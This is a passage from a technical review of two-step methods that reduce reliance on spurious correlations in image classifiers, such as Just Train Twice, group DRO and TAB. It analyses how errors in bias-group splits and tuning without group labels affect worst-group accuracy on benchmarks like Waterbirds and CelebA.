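Precision and recall are more informative, but they can also mislead when computed over both classes together. In the error set of Just Train Twice, overall precision is 46%, but it is 95% for landbirds (69 of the 73 flagged examples conflict with the bias) and only 26% for waterbirds (49 of 185). Whether a background is misleading depends on the class, so it makes sense to follow the effect of errors within each class.

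### Upweighting within one class

Suppose a class has $n_c$ conflicting and $n_a$ aligned examples, and the second step counts each flagged example $\lambda$ times. Of the conflicting examples, $r n_c$ have weight $\lambda$ and the other $(1-r) n_c$ have weight one, for a total of $n_c(1 + (\lambda - 1) r)$. The same reasoning applies to the aligned examples with $f$ in place of $r$, so the ratio of conflicting to aligned weight is

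$$\frac{n_c\,\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\, r\big)}{n_a\,\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\, f\big)}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this ratio approaches $n_c r / (n_a f)$, the ratio of correctly to incorrectly flagged examples. The share of the weight on bias-conflicting examples therefore approaches the precision of the split in that class.

In a class with 50 conflicting and 950 aligned examples, a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.04 mean that 40 conflicting and 38 aligned examples are flagged. With $\lambda = 20$, the conflicting examples have a total weight of $50 \times 16.2 = 810$ and the aligned ones $950 \times 1.76 = 1{,}672$, so the conflicting share rises from 5% to about 33%. As $\lambda$ increases, the share approaches a limit of $40/78$, or about 51%, but reaching 50% would take a $\lambda$ of about 450. The final model would then depend heavily on the 78 flagged images.

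If a split flags examples at random, $r$ equals $f$ and no factor changes the ratio. Experiments with random labels are consistent with this. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares random labels with labels mined from the features of a diffusion model, using the same second step for both. Worst-group accuracy was lower with random labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST, and the mined labels raised both worst-group and mean accuracy. BiaSwap likewise lost its gain on conflicting faces when it paired images at random.

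The same rule applies to methods with continuous weights, with the average weights of the conflicting and aligned examples replacing the two brackets. Memorisation in the first step therefore matters. Lee and colleagues found that conflicting examples in the biased model's training data narrow the gap between these two averages.

### The reweighted Waterbirds data

Upweighting the error set of Just Train Twice by $\lambda = 100$ almost removes the correlation between bird and background, even though the set has low precision. By weight, about 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are on water, compared with 95% and 5% before reweighting.

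The two classes reach this result differently. Among waterbirds, the many false alarms keep most of the weight on water backgrounds. Among landbirds, recall is only 37.5%, but false alarms are rare, so a large factor moves most of the weight onto water. The errors in the two classes happen to offset each other at this factor. With $\lambda = 20$, the shares on water would be 79% for waterbirds and 29% for landbirds, leaving a strong correlation between class and background. With $\lambda = 200$, they would be 74% and 76%, and any larger factor would associate water slightly more with landbirds. In this case, increasing $\lambda$ can partly make up for low recall.

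Liu and colleagues changed the error set in several ways and retrained the final model each time. The next table shows their results alongside the calculated mix that each change would produce at $\lambda = 100$ (middle columns).

| Images with extra weight | Waterbirds: share on water | Landbirds: share on water | Waterbirds' share of total weight | Measured worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
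| None (ordinary training) | 95% | 5% | 23% | 72.6% |
| Standard error set | 75% | 64% | 64% | 86.7% |
| Error set without waterbirds on water | 18% | 64% | 35% | 80.7% |
| Error set with its aligned images replaced by random aligned ones | 47% | 33% | 30% | Significantly lower than standard |
| All truly conflicting images | 16% | 84% | 23% | 75.9% |

Liu and colleagues blame label imbalance for the fall from 86.7% to 80.7%, since waterbirds are the rare class. But the weights suggest another cause, a reversed correlation between bird type and background. Without the flagged waterbirds on water, only 18% of the waterbird weight is on water, compared with 64% of the landbird weight, so a model trained on this mix could learn that water indicates a landbird. The classes are about as unequal as before, with waterbirds carrying 35% of the weight instead of 64%.

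The replacement test fits the label-imbalance explanation better. Random aligned images are mostly landbirds on land, so replacing the aligned part of the error set lowered the waterbirds' share of the weight to 30%. The backgrounds stayed fairly balanced, at 47% and 33%, but worst-group accuracy still fell significantly. So class balance probably matters too, and both effects may contribute to the drop in the removal test.

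Accuracy on each group would help show whether the reversed correlation or the shortage of waterbirds caused the drop. The reversed correlation should mainly hurt waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the shortage should hurt waterbirds on both backgrounds. Changing the upweight factor would be another check. Liu and colleagues ran similar removal tests in their appendix with the factor they had tuned for the full error set, and they note that this could account for the drop they saw. Without the flagged waterbirds on water, a factor of about 33 would put roughly 39% of each class's weight on water backgrounds. If accuracy recovered at that factor, the reversed correlation would be the more likely cause.

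Another test kept the number of flagged images in each group the same but replaced each flagged image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. So on Waterbirds, the final model depends on how many images from each group are in the error set and hardly at all on which ones. The paper reports this test for only one dataset, and the choice of images could matter more when the images within a group vary widely.

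The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the split uses true bias labels and so has no errors, yet did much worse than the noisy error set. If Liu and colleagues used a factor of 100 here too, the correlation would have reversed almost completely. A factor of 19 would have balanced the backgrounds in both classes, but waterbirds would still have had only 23% of the weight.

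On CelebA the gap was larger, with 57.2% for the true conflicting examples and 81.1% for the error set. The conflicting examples there are 1,387 blond men and 71,629 women without blond hair. Upweighting all of them by a factor of 50 would cut blond people's share of the total weight from 15% to about 2.5%. A single factor for all conflicting examples cannot balance four groups of very different sizes, even with a perfect split. Liu and colleagues make the same point and note that weighting each group separately works much better.

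### Perturbation sensitivity

Kumar's method, published in August 2026, weights the groups separately. It looks for conflicting examples using a fully trained network, which has already memorised them. Kumar reasons that the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but fits conflicting ones through details specific to each image, so a small change to the input should change its predictions on conflicting images more easily.

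The method blurs every training image with a filter about a tenth of the image's width and flags the image if the predicted class changes. It needs only two predictions per image, with no group labels and no stopping epoch to choose. The flags split each class into two parts, and a new network trains on batches that draw equally often from all four parts.

| Group | Flagged | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, estimated groups | Accuracy, true groups |
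|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The method flagged 462 images, almost twice the 240 that conflict with the bias, and still closed 82% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and training with true groups. The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur or run other methods for comparison.

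The flips may have another cause. Blurring removes fine detail such as feathers and beaks but leaves the colour of the background, so it may push the network back towards its background rule. If so, the method should fail on a bias that consists of fine detail, whether or not the network has memorised the exceptions.

### Are missed examples worse than false alarms?

Kumar concludes that precision matters less than recall, because giving extra weight to an aligned image does little harm. Judged by the ratio of conflicting to aligned weight, this holds only when the factor $\lambda$ is small. Removing every false alarm multiplies the ratio by $1 + (\lambda - 1) f$, which keeps growing with $\lambda$. Finding every missed example multiplies it by $\lambda / (1 + (\lambda - 1) r)$, which never exceeds $1/r$, so raising recall from 0.7 to 1 can improve the ratio by at most 43%.

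Kumar's own second step has no upweight factor, because it gives the flagged and unflagged parts of a class equal weight. If $P$ is the precision within the class and $M$ is the share of conflicting examples among the unflagged ones, the conflicting share of the weight is

$$\frac{P + M}{2}.$$

The unflagged part is large and contains few conflicting examples, so $M$ is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on precision. The table below applies both formulas to Kumar's landbirds, of which 5% are on water. The method flagged about 130 of the 184 on water and 256 of the 3,498 on land.

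| Second step | Share on water, actual split | Without false alarms | Without missed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, $\lambda = 2$ | 7.7% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Upweighting, $\lambda = 5$ | 13.5% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| Upweighting, $\lambda = 20$ | 24.1% | 43.1% | 30.6% |
| Equal weight for both parts | 17.7% | 50.8% | 20.9% |

For this split, the two kinds of error are about equally harmful at $\lambda = 5$. When both parts have equal weight, as in Kumar's experiment, removing the false alarms would nearly triple the share on water, while finding the missed images would add only three points. In terms of balance, the claim is backwards for the method it accompanies.

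The measured accuracies also support this, but only weakly. Recall was almost the same for both conflicting groups, but precision was 34% among landbirds and 51% among waterbirds. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 27% of the gain that true groups would have given, compared with 82% for waterbirds on land. However, drawing equally from all four parts also raises waterbirds from 23% to 50% of the training examples, which should help waterbirds on land however accurate the split is. Kumar did not test class balancing alone, but it reached 81.9% in experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, so it could account for much of Kumar's gain.

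Higher recall makes the upweighted set more varied, a benefit that the formulas leave out. A precise split that flags only three bias-conflicting images could balance the weights perfectly, but the model might still learn very little from them.

### Filtered and plain error sets

Diffusing DeBias directly tests the effect of trading recall for precision. Its two-step version normally flags a misclassified image only if its loss is also unusually high. Ciranni and colleagues repeated the experiments without this filter. Both versions train the final model with group DRO.

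| Test | With the filter | All misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 90.8% ± 0.7 | 90.3% ± 0.4 |
| BAR, average | 70.4% ± 1.4 | 70.6% ± 0.2 |
| bFFHQ, conflicting faces | 74.7% ± 2.4 | 71.4% ± 0.9 |
| bFFHQ, average | 81.3% ± 0.9 | 82.4% ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet-A, average | 39.8% ± 0.5 | 38.1% ± 1.0 |

The filter makes no clear difference on Waterbirds or BAR. On bFFHQ it adds 3.3 points on conflicting faces, and Ciranni and colleagues conclude that a precise selection matters most when the bias is strongest. This agrees with the formula for precision, which falls as conflicting examples become rarer. With perfect recall and a 4% false-positive rate, precision would be 57% if 5% of the examples were conflicting, but only 11% if 0.5% were.

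But the filter did not make the bFFHQ model better overall. Half of the test faces conflict with the bias, so the averages imply accuracy on aligned faces of about 88% with the filter and 93% without it. The filter raised accuracy on conflicting faces while lowering it on aligned ones, and the gain is not large compared with the variation over three runs. Even training with the plain error set, whose precision was perhaps 11% or less, gave accuracy on conflicting faces 11 points higher than ordinary training.

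### Adding known errors to group labels

A more controlled approach is to corrupt a known fraction of the true group labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) did this for last-layer retraining in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They flipped each example's bias label with probability $p$, balanced the groups according to the corrupted labels, and retrained the last layer of an otherwise frozen network.

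If a fraction $c$ of a class conflicts with the bias, the precision of the corrupted labels is

$$P = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{(1-p)\,c + p\,(1-c)}.$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $p = 0.05$, half of the examples flagged as conflicting are actually aligned, so balancing raises the conflicting share to about 25% instead of 50%. The share falls to 16% at $p = 0.1$ and 9% at $p = 0.2$. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from mislabeled aligned examples, because there are so many aligned examples.

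Stromberg and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ rises, until it equals that of ordinary training at $p = 0.5$. The result is the same whether the second step discards examples from large groups or gives more weight to examples from small groups. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear classifier with squared loss, and four groups whose features have the same spread.

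Their experiments use half of each dataset's validation set for retraining and the other half, with correct labels, for choosing settings. The next table gives worst-group accuracy when they balance the groups by discarding examples and average the classifiers from ten random draws. The second column is calculated from the counts of blond men (182) and blond women (2,874) in the CelebA validation set.

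| Labels flipped | CelebA: share of men among blond people after balancing | CelebA | Colored MNIST, two classes | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 83.8% | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 79.2% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| 15% | 13.8% | 78.7% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 10.9% | 77.3% | 93.8% | 91.8% |

On CelebA, accuracy drops by eight points over the first 10% of errors and then levels off. The share of men follows a similar curve. Accuracy on Colored MNIST drops little, perhaps partly because 10% of its digits conflict with the bias, so a larger part of the flagged set is flagged correctly.

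The Waterbirds column is flat because the validation backgrounds are balanced from the start and random flips leave them balanced. Noise also had little effect on CivilComments, because identity mentions there are only modestly unbalanced. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply at 5% and 10% noise, then levelled off at the accuracy of retraining without any balancing. Tests on balanced retraining data therefore do not show how well a method would work with a poor split of biased data.

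Stromberg and colleagues also found that discarding examples gave more variable results than reweighting them. Discarding leaves a smaller dataset, and the result depends on which examples happen to be kept. Averaging over ten random draws, as deep feature reweighting does, reduced this variation.

Their own method uses no group labels for retraining. It trains a last layer with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, so that the layer relies on a few dominant features, and upweights the examples that this layer misclassifies. On CelebA it reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%, about the same as with true group labels of which 5% were flipped, and four points better than with 10% flipped. An estimated split can therefore be more useful than human labels that contain a moderate number of errors.

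Changing the penalty on this first layer also shows how strongly the final result depends on the split. When Stromberg and colleagues replaced the $\ell_1$ penalty in the first step with an $\ell_2$ penalty and kept $\ell_1$ in the second, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. It barely changed on the balanced Waterbirds data.

### Group DRO and systematic errors

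Group DRO has a partial defence against random errors that fixed weights lack. Let $L_c$ and $L_a$ be the average losses on the conflicting and aligned examples of a class. If the errors are random, the flagged part has an average loss of $P L_c + (1-P) L_a$ and the unflagged part $M L_c + (1-M) L_a$. The difference is

$$(P - M)(L_c - L_a).$$

As long as flagged examples are more likely to conflict than unflagged ones, the flagged part has the higher average loss whenever the model does worse on conflicting examples. Group DRO then keeps moving weight to the flagged part until the losses on conflicting and aligned examples, $L_c$ and $L_a$, are equal. With $P = 0.3$, $M = 0.02$, $L_c = 2$ and $L_a = 0.1$, the flagged and unflagged parts have losses of 0.67 and 0.14, which are still clearly different. But conflicting examples can never receive more than a share $P$ of the total weight, and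 chance variation can more easily hide a smaller difference in loss.

*BARACK* (2022) tests how errors in predicted group labels affect the final model. Its partly supervised method predicts group labels and runs group DRO on them, and its worst-group accuracy came close to that of group DRO with true labels even when the predictions were fairly inaccurate. To find out why, the researchers randomly flipped true labels to match the predictions' error rates for each group. In most settings, group DRO gave similar worst-group accuracy with both sets of labels, so the prediction errors did about as little harm as random errors at the same rates.

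The exception was a version of MNIST called U-MNIST, where the predicted labels gave lower accuracy than random flips at the same rate. Errors can do more harm when they follow a pattern. For example, if a split misses all conflicting images of one kind, they end up in a large unflagged group and barely affect its average loss. This may also be why George's clusters did worse than random groups on CelebA.

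Precision, recall and false-positive rates cannot detect such patterns, because they count errors without distinguishing which examples are affected. Identification models seem especially prone to patterned errors, because the conflicting examples they miss are the ones they have already learned to classify. The swap test on Waterbirds is reassuring on this point, but there is no similar test for the other datasets.

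### How much a better split would help

Methods that infer groups perform much worse than methods given true group labels, a gap that *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) attributes to inaccurate inference. The paper proposes predicting the bias attribute with a classifier trained to find an attribute that correlates strongly with the label in the training data but less strongly in a comparison dataset.

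The noise experiments support this view for second steps that treat each estimated group separately. On CelebA, removing 10% random errors from the labels improved last-layer retraining by eight points. The argument is weaker for Just Train Twice, where perfect labels for aligned and conflicting examples lowered accuracy. To benefit from a more precise split, the second step needs to weight each class's conflicting examples separately, or at least have its upweight factor retuned.

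A better split is also harder to get when there are fewer conflicting examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO and deep feature reweighting with true groups and with groups from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heat maps of the image regions behind a model's predictions. Most of the datasets used only 800 training images, with 98% of a class aligned. A class of 400 then has eight conflicting images, and a false-positive rate of 2% wrongly flags about eight aligned images as conflicting.

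Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance, which limited the practical use of methods that need group labels. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups is particularly sensitive to errors in the split, because the smallest estimated group sets the size of all the others. If that group has eight images and four of them don't belong there, the new last layer has only four conflicting images of that class to learn from, apart from any that the split missed.

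## Choosing settings when no bias labels exist

Just Train Twice trains both of its models without bias labels, but choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with group labels. Relying on labeled validation data is common practice. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, list nine methods that need group labels for validation but not for training, including Learning from Failure, CVaR DRO, EIIL and SELF. To label a validation set, someone has to know what the bias is, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in real applications.

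### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues repeated their tuning with average validation accuracy as the criterion, which needs only class labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy under both criteria and the ratio of the two accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Ratio | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Ratio |
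|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 1.2 | 36.1% | 64.4% | 1.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 1.8 | 24.4% | 77.2% | 3.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 1.4 | 40.6% | 81.1% | 2.0 |

Without validation labels, Just Train Twice does about as well as the fully trained ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues, which reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Almost all of its advantage over ERM on these datasets therefore depends on the labelled validation set. Without those labels, Learning from Failure does much worse than ERM.

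Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call a ratio of this kind the price of unawareness. If $\text{WGA}(\gamma)$ is the worst-group test accuracy with settings $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\text{acc}}$ are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy, the price is

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_\gamma \text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{acc}})}.$$

A value of 1 means that group labels would not have led to a better choice. The measurements used a ResNet-18 and, on CelebA, 15% of the training data. The next table also gives the mean over all the settings tried, which is the expected result of picking settings at random.

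| Method | Waterbirds: chosen by average accuracy | Waterbirds: mean of all settings | Waterbirds: best setting (arithmetic) | CelebA: chosen by average accuracy | CelebA: mean of all settings | CelebA: best setting (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 68% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 67% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | 60% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 47% |

On these two datasets, choosing by average accuracy was no better than choosing at random, and for Just Train Twice it was worse. Even the best settings for Just Train Twice fell far short of the results in the first table. The search covered only $T$ and $\lambda$. The learning rate and penalty were those that suited ordinary training, and average accuracy determined when training stopped. The smaller network probably also contributes to the gap.

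### Why average accuracy favours the biased model

A validation set drawn like the training set has the same bias, so conflicting examples hardly affect average accuracy. Suppose 5% of the examples conflict with the bias, and a new setting raises accuracy on them from 70% to 90% while lowering accuracy on aligned examples from 99% to 97%. Average accuracy changes by $0.05 \times 20 - 0.95 \times 2 = -0.9$ points, so choosing settings by average accuracy would rule out the better one.

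Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training (ERM). Liu and colleagues see this option as a safeguard, because tuning on a large enough validation set with group labels should never lead to a worse choice than ERM. When settings are chosen by average accuracy, the option has the opposite effect, because the search can always return to something close to ERM. They found that tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker penalties and longer training.

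Early stopping adds a second problem. While training a network on Waterbirds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw accuracy on aligned validation images fall temporarily while accuracy on conflicting ones kept rising. Average accuracy fell too, so a rule that stops training when the average declines would stop just as the network was improving on the rare groups.

Average accuracy is a less misleading guide for choosing settings when debiasing also raises it. In a task of classifying coloured digits as even or odd, where 99% of the images follow the bias, Just Train Twice tuned for average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 93.1% compared with 85.5%. Tuning the same method on photographs may still require bias labels.

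### How few labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned Just Train Twice on smaller parts of the labelled validation sets. The counts of rare images in the table are estimates from the group sizes in the full sets.

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond men | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
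| One tenth | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds set (119 images) and a twentieth of the CelebA set (993 faces) were enough. The paper's caption places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but its table and text show it on Waterbirds.

Such small samples can work because the search compares only a few settings, and some of them differ widely in accuracy. With 13 waterbirds on land, one image changes the group's accuracy by almost eight points. That is too coarse to separate similar models but enough to reject one that relies on the background. Chance clearly plays a part, since the one-tenth sample gave a better result than the one-fifth sample. The paper gives only one figure for each size.

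The 119 labels are also more useful than 119 labels on randomly chosen new data, because the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds. A random sample of 119 images with the training set's skew would contain only one or two waterbirds on land. CelebA is the more realistic case, because blond men are about as rare in its validation set as in training. Just Train Twice needed nearly a thousand labelled faces from CelebA to include about nine blond men.

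### Which groups to label

Labels also have to record the right attribute. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built datasets in which the obvious grouping is the wrong one. In their chest X-rays, the class is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut is a pacemaker. The shortcut holds in 87.5% of the training images overall, but in 95% for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that relies on pacemakers can therefore show a gap between the sexes that sex itself does not cause. The design follows a real case in which chest drains and ECG wires explained such a gap.

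They built three more datasets in the same way, from handwritten digits, CelebA and online comments. Each has a shortcut attribute and one other attribute, such as sex. The test sets contain all eight combinations of class, shortcut and other attribute in equal numbers.

Alloula and colleagues varied the groups used in training by four supervised methods, including group DRO and resampling. Groups that combined class and shortcut improved accuracy on the unbiased test set. Grouping by another attribute gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. For example, balancing men and women does not weaken the link between pacemakers and disease, so a gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in training.

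They then ran Just Train Twice, which uses the groups only to choose a model on the validation set. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy, on the unbiased test sets.

| Validation groups | Digits | Chest X-rays | CelebA | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| Class and shortcut | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
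| Aligned and conflicting | 0.936 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Class and further attribute | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.947 | 0.786 |
| Class, shortcut and further attribute | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Class only | 0.890 | 0.734 | 0.947 | 0.776 |
| No groups | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.786 |

Without validation groups, Just Train Twice gained 0.133 on the digits and changed by between −0.019 and 0.005 on the other three datasets. With groups based on class and shortcut, it also gained 0.051 on the X-rays and 0.026 on the comments. CelebA provides little evidence either way because ordinary training already scores 0.943 on it. Random groups gave exactly the same results as no groups on all four datasets.

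Many entries are identical, which suggests that different groupings often selected the same model. On the X-rays, for example, grouping by class and sex gave the same result as grouping by class and pacemaker. A wrong grouping therefore seems less harmful in validation than in training, though on the comments it still made Just Train Twice do worse than ordinary training. Finer groups are not always better. Using all eight combinations gave the worst X-ray result, perhaps because the dataset is small and the rarest combinations each account for only one image in 80.

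### Fixed settings for all datasets

One way to avoid tuning is to use the same settings for every dataset. Seo and colleagues used eight clusters per class throughout, Lee and colleagues kept the settings of BiasEnsemble unchanged, and Nam and colleagues did not tune the exponent $q$ of Learning from Failure. This approach assumes that new data resemble the benchmarks on which the developers chose the settings. The assumption fails for Just Train Twice, whose best values of $T$ and $\lambda$ differ widely between datasets.

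Reported results for MaskTune, a method from 2022, vary widely even though the method is simple. It trains an ordinary model, masks the image regions the model relies on most, and fine-tunes the model on the masked images. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on Waterbirds for MaskTune, without any validation procedure. In the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, it reached 35.7% with its threshold chosen by average accuracy, and the best threshold would have given only about 54%. They also found that masking can remove the features that define the class.

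A fixed setting is safer if accuracy changes little around it, as with automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds.

### Pseudo-groups in the validation data

Unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), from Tsirigotis and colleagues, replaces the missing bias labels for the validation set with a biased model's predictions. A network first learns features from images without labels through self-supervised learning, for instance by matching two altered versions of the same image. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from these frozen features. Because this classifier has little capacity to memorise exceptions, its predicted class $\hat b$ can stand in for the bias attribute. For Waterbirds, the features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead.

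Crossing the true class $y$ with $\hat b$ divides the validation set into $K^2$ cells for $K$ classes. The selection score is the average accuracy over the cells,

$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,\, \hat b} \text{accuracy}(y, \hat b),$$

or, when there are few classes, the accuracy in the worst cell. On Waterbirds, a waterbird that the linear classifier takes for a landbird goes into a different cell from one that it recognises. If the classifier follows the background, the four cells resemble the four true groups.

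The same predictions are used to train the final model $h$, which starts from the pretrained network. During training, its output for each class is shifted according to how common that class is among examples with the same $\hat b$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat b)\big).$$

Suppose 98% of the images that the linear classifier classifies as "landbird" show landbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the shift is $\log 0.98 \approx -0.02$ for landbirds and $\log 0.02 \approx -3.9$ for waterbirds. The shift alone gives an ordinary landbird a probability of 98%, so the network learns little from it. For a waterbird on land, the network has to overcome a deficit of 3.9, and the background doesn't help. At test time, the network predicts without the shift.

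With no bias labels in training or validation, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where the standard deviation over five runs was 3.7 points. Just Train Twice needed bias labels for validation to reach about the same accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang had already proposed using an early-stopped network to form validation groups in 2021. Tsirigotis and colleagues list that method's accuracy as 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA.

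The score is an informative but imperfect guide to test accuracy averaged over the true groups. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, the correlation between the two was 0.82 across the runs of a settings search. It was 0.69 when the proxy was trained end to end on the class labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that such a proxy can fit the whole training set, which makes the score little more than ordinary accuracy.

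This approach assumes that the proxy's mistakes follow the bias and that the validation set contains enough conflicting examples to fill the cells. If the Waterbirds validation set were the same size but as skewed as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. The search also has to cover the learning rate, the weight penalty, $\eta$, a calibration temperature and the length of pretraining. However, default values for $\eta$ and the temperature gave 62.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training.

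### Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead removed the settings that need tuning. Despite its name, their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), repeats existing images and generates no new ones:

1. Train an ordinary model until it has converged, and record the loss of every training example after each epoch.
2. Within each class, run k-means on these loss histories with two clusters.
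3. Repeat randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other one.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged training set.

The full history replaces the stopping time $T$, much as averaging over epochs does in epoch-ensembling. Equal cluster sizes replace the upweight factor $\lambda$.

TAB's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.9%, compared with 44.9% for ordinary training and 44.5% for Just Train Twice tuned by average accuracy. On CelebA, TAB reached 40.0%, about five points above ordinary training and level with Learning from Failure. These are the best results without labels in that comparison, but they are low. According to the earlier table, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure would have done better than TAB on both datasets with their best settings.

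TAB assumes that conflicting examples form the smaller cluster in each class. On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained 41% of the conflicting images, slightly less than the error set of Just Train Twice. The paper also reports that conflicting images make up 66.5% of the enlarged training set, but the procedure can't produce a share above about 53%. The smaller clusters fill exactly half of the new set, and conflicting images in the other half could add only about 3 percentage points. The 66.5% may instead be the share within the smaller clusters.

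TAB still needs some tuning. It takes its learning rate and penalty from ordinary training, and training of the final model stops based on average validation accuracy, the criterion that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues criticise. TAB also leaves the classes about as imbalanced as before, which may limit it on CelebA, where class weighting alone helps.

TAB's main advantages are low compute and low risk, so someone who doesn't know whether their data are biased would lose little by trying it. One run of TAB took at most 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on coloured digits, while the full settings search for Just Train Twice took almost 15 times as long as TAB. On a dataset of 200 bird species with no known bias, average accuracy was 73.0% for TAB, 74.8% for ordinary training and 69.9% for Just Train Twice.

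### A procedure without bias labels

No experiment has tested the following steps as a whole, but each follows from the results above.

1. Train an ordinary model with balanced classes as a reference.
2. Train a linear classifier on frozen features from a self-supervised or general pretrained network, and use its predictions to divide the validation set into cells.
3. Look at the images it misclassifies. If they share a visible feature with the class it mistook them for, such as a background, the cells probably follow a bias. If they are mostly blurred or mislabelled, don't use the cells for tuning.
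4. Train a few candidates that depend little on their settings, such as automatic feature reweighting at two or three strengths and TAB with balanced classes. Include both a weak and a strong $\ell_2$ penalty.
5. Choose the candidate with the best worst-cell accuracy, or the best average over cells if the smallest cell has fewer than about 20 images. Keep the reference model unless a candidate clearly beats it.

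If step 3 shows no recognisable bias, the reference model is the safer choice. Alloula and colleagues likewise advise against mitigation when nobody knows whether the available attributes are related to the bias.

### A procedure with about a hundred labels

1. Follow the first three steps above to identify the likely shortcut, and label that attribute, not whichever one is easiest to record.
2. In a two-class problem, label about 50 suspected conflicting validation images from each class. If a third of them truly conflict with the bias, this gives about 17 conflicting and 33 aligned images per class. That is slightly more of the rarest group than Liu and colleagues had in a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set.
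3. Compare a few widely spaced settings, including ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy on these images. With 17 images in a group, each one counts for about six points, so treat differences of less than ten points as ties and use the cell scores to decide between them.
4. Keep the labelled images out of training. Because a model's mistakes determined which images to label, they are probably harder than average, so use them to rank settings and not to estimate the accuracy of the final model.

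## Data on which the two steps fail

No choice of settings helps if the data violate an assumption the method depends on. Most two-step methods assume that the class labels are correct, that some training examples conflict with the bias, and that the first model learns the bias more easily than the class. Many also work best with a single bias, and all assume that there is a bias to remove.

### Wrong class labels

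A model that follows the bias misclassifies conflicting examples, but it also "misclassifies" aligned examples with a wrong label. Suppose a share $c$ of a two-class dataset conflicts with the bias, annotators give a random share $\eta$ of all examples the wrong label, and the first model uses only the background. The share of its error set that is both conflicting and correctly labelled is then

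$$\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{c\,(1-\eta) + (1-c)\,\eta}.$$

When $c = \eta = 0.05$, half of the examples in the error set have wrong labels. If $\eta$ stays at 0.05 and $c$ drops to 0.005, as in the harder version of bFFHQ, the share rises to more than 90%.

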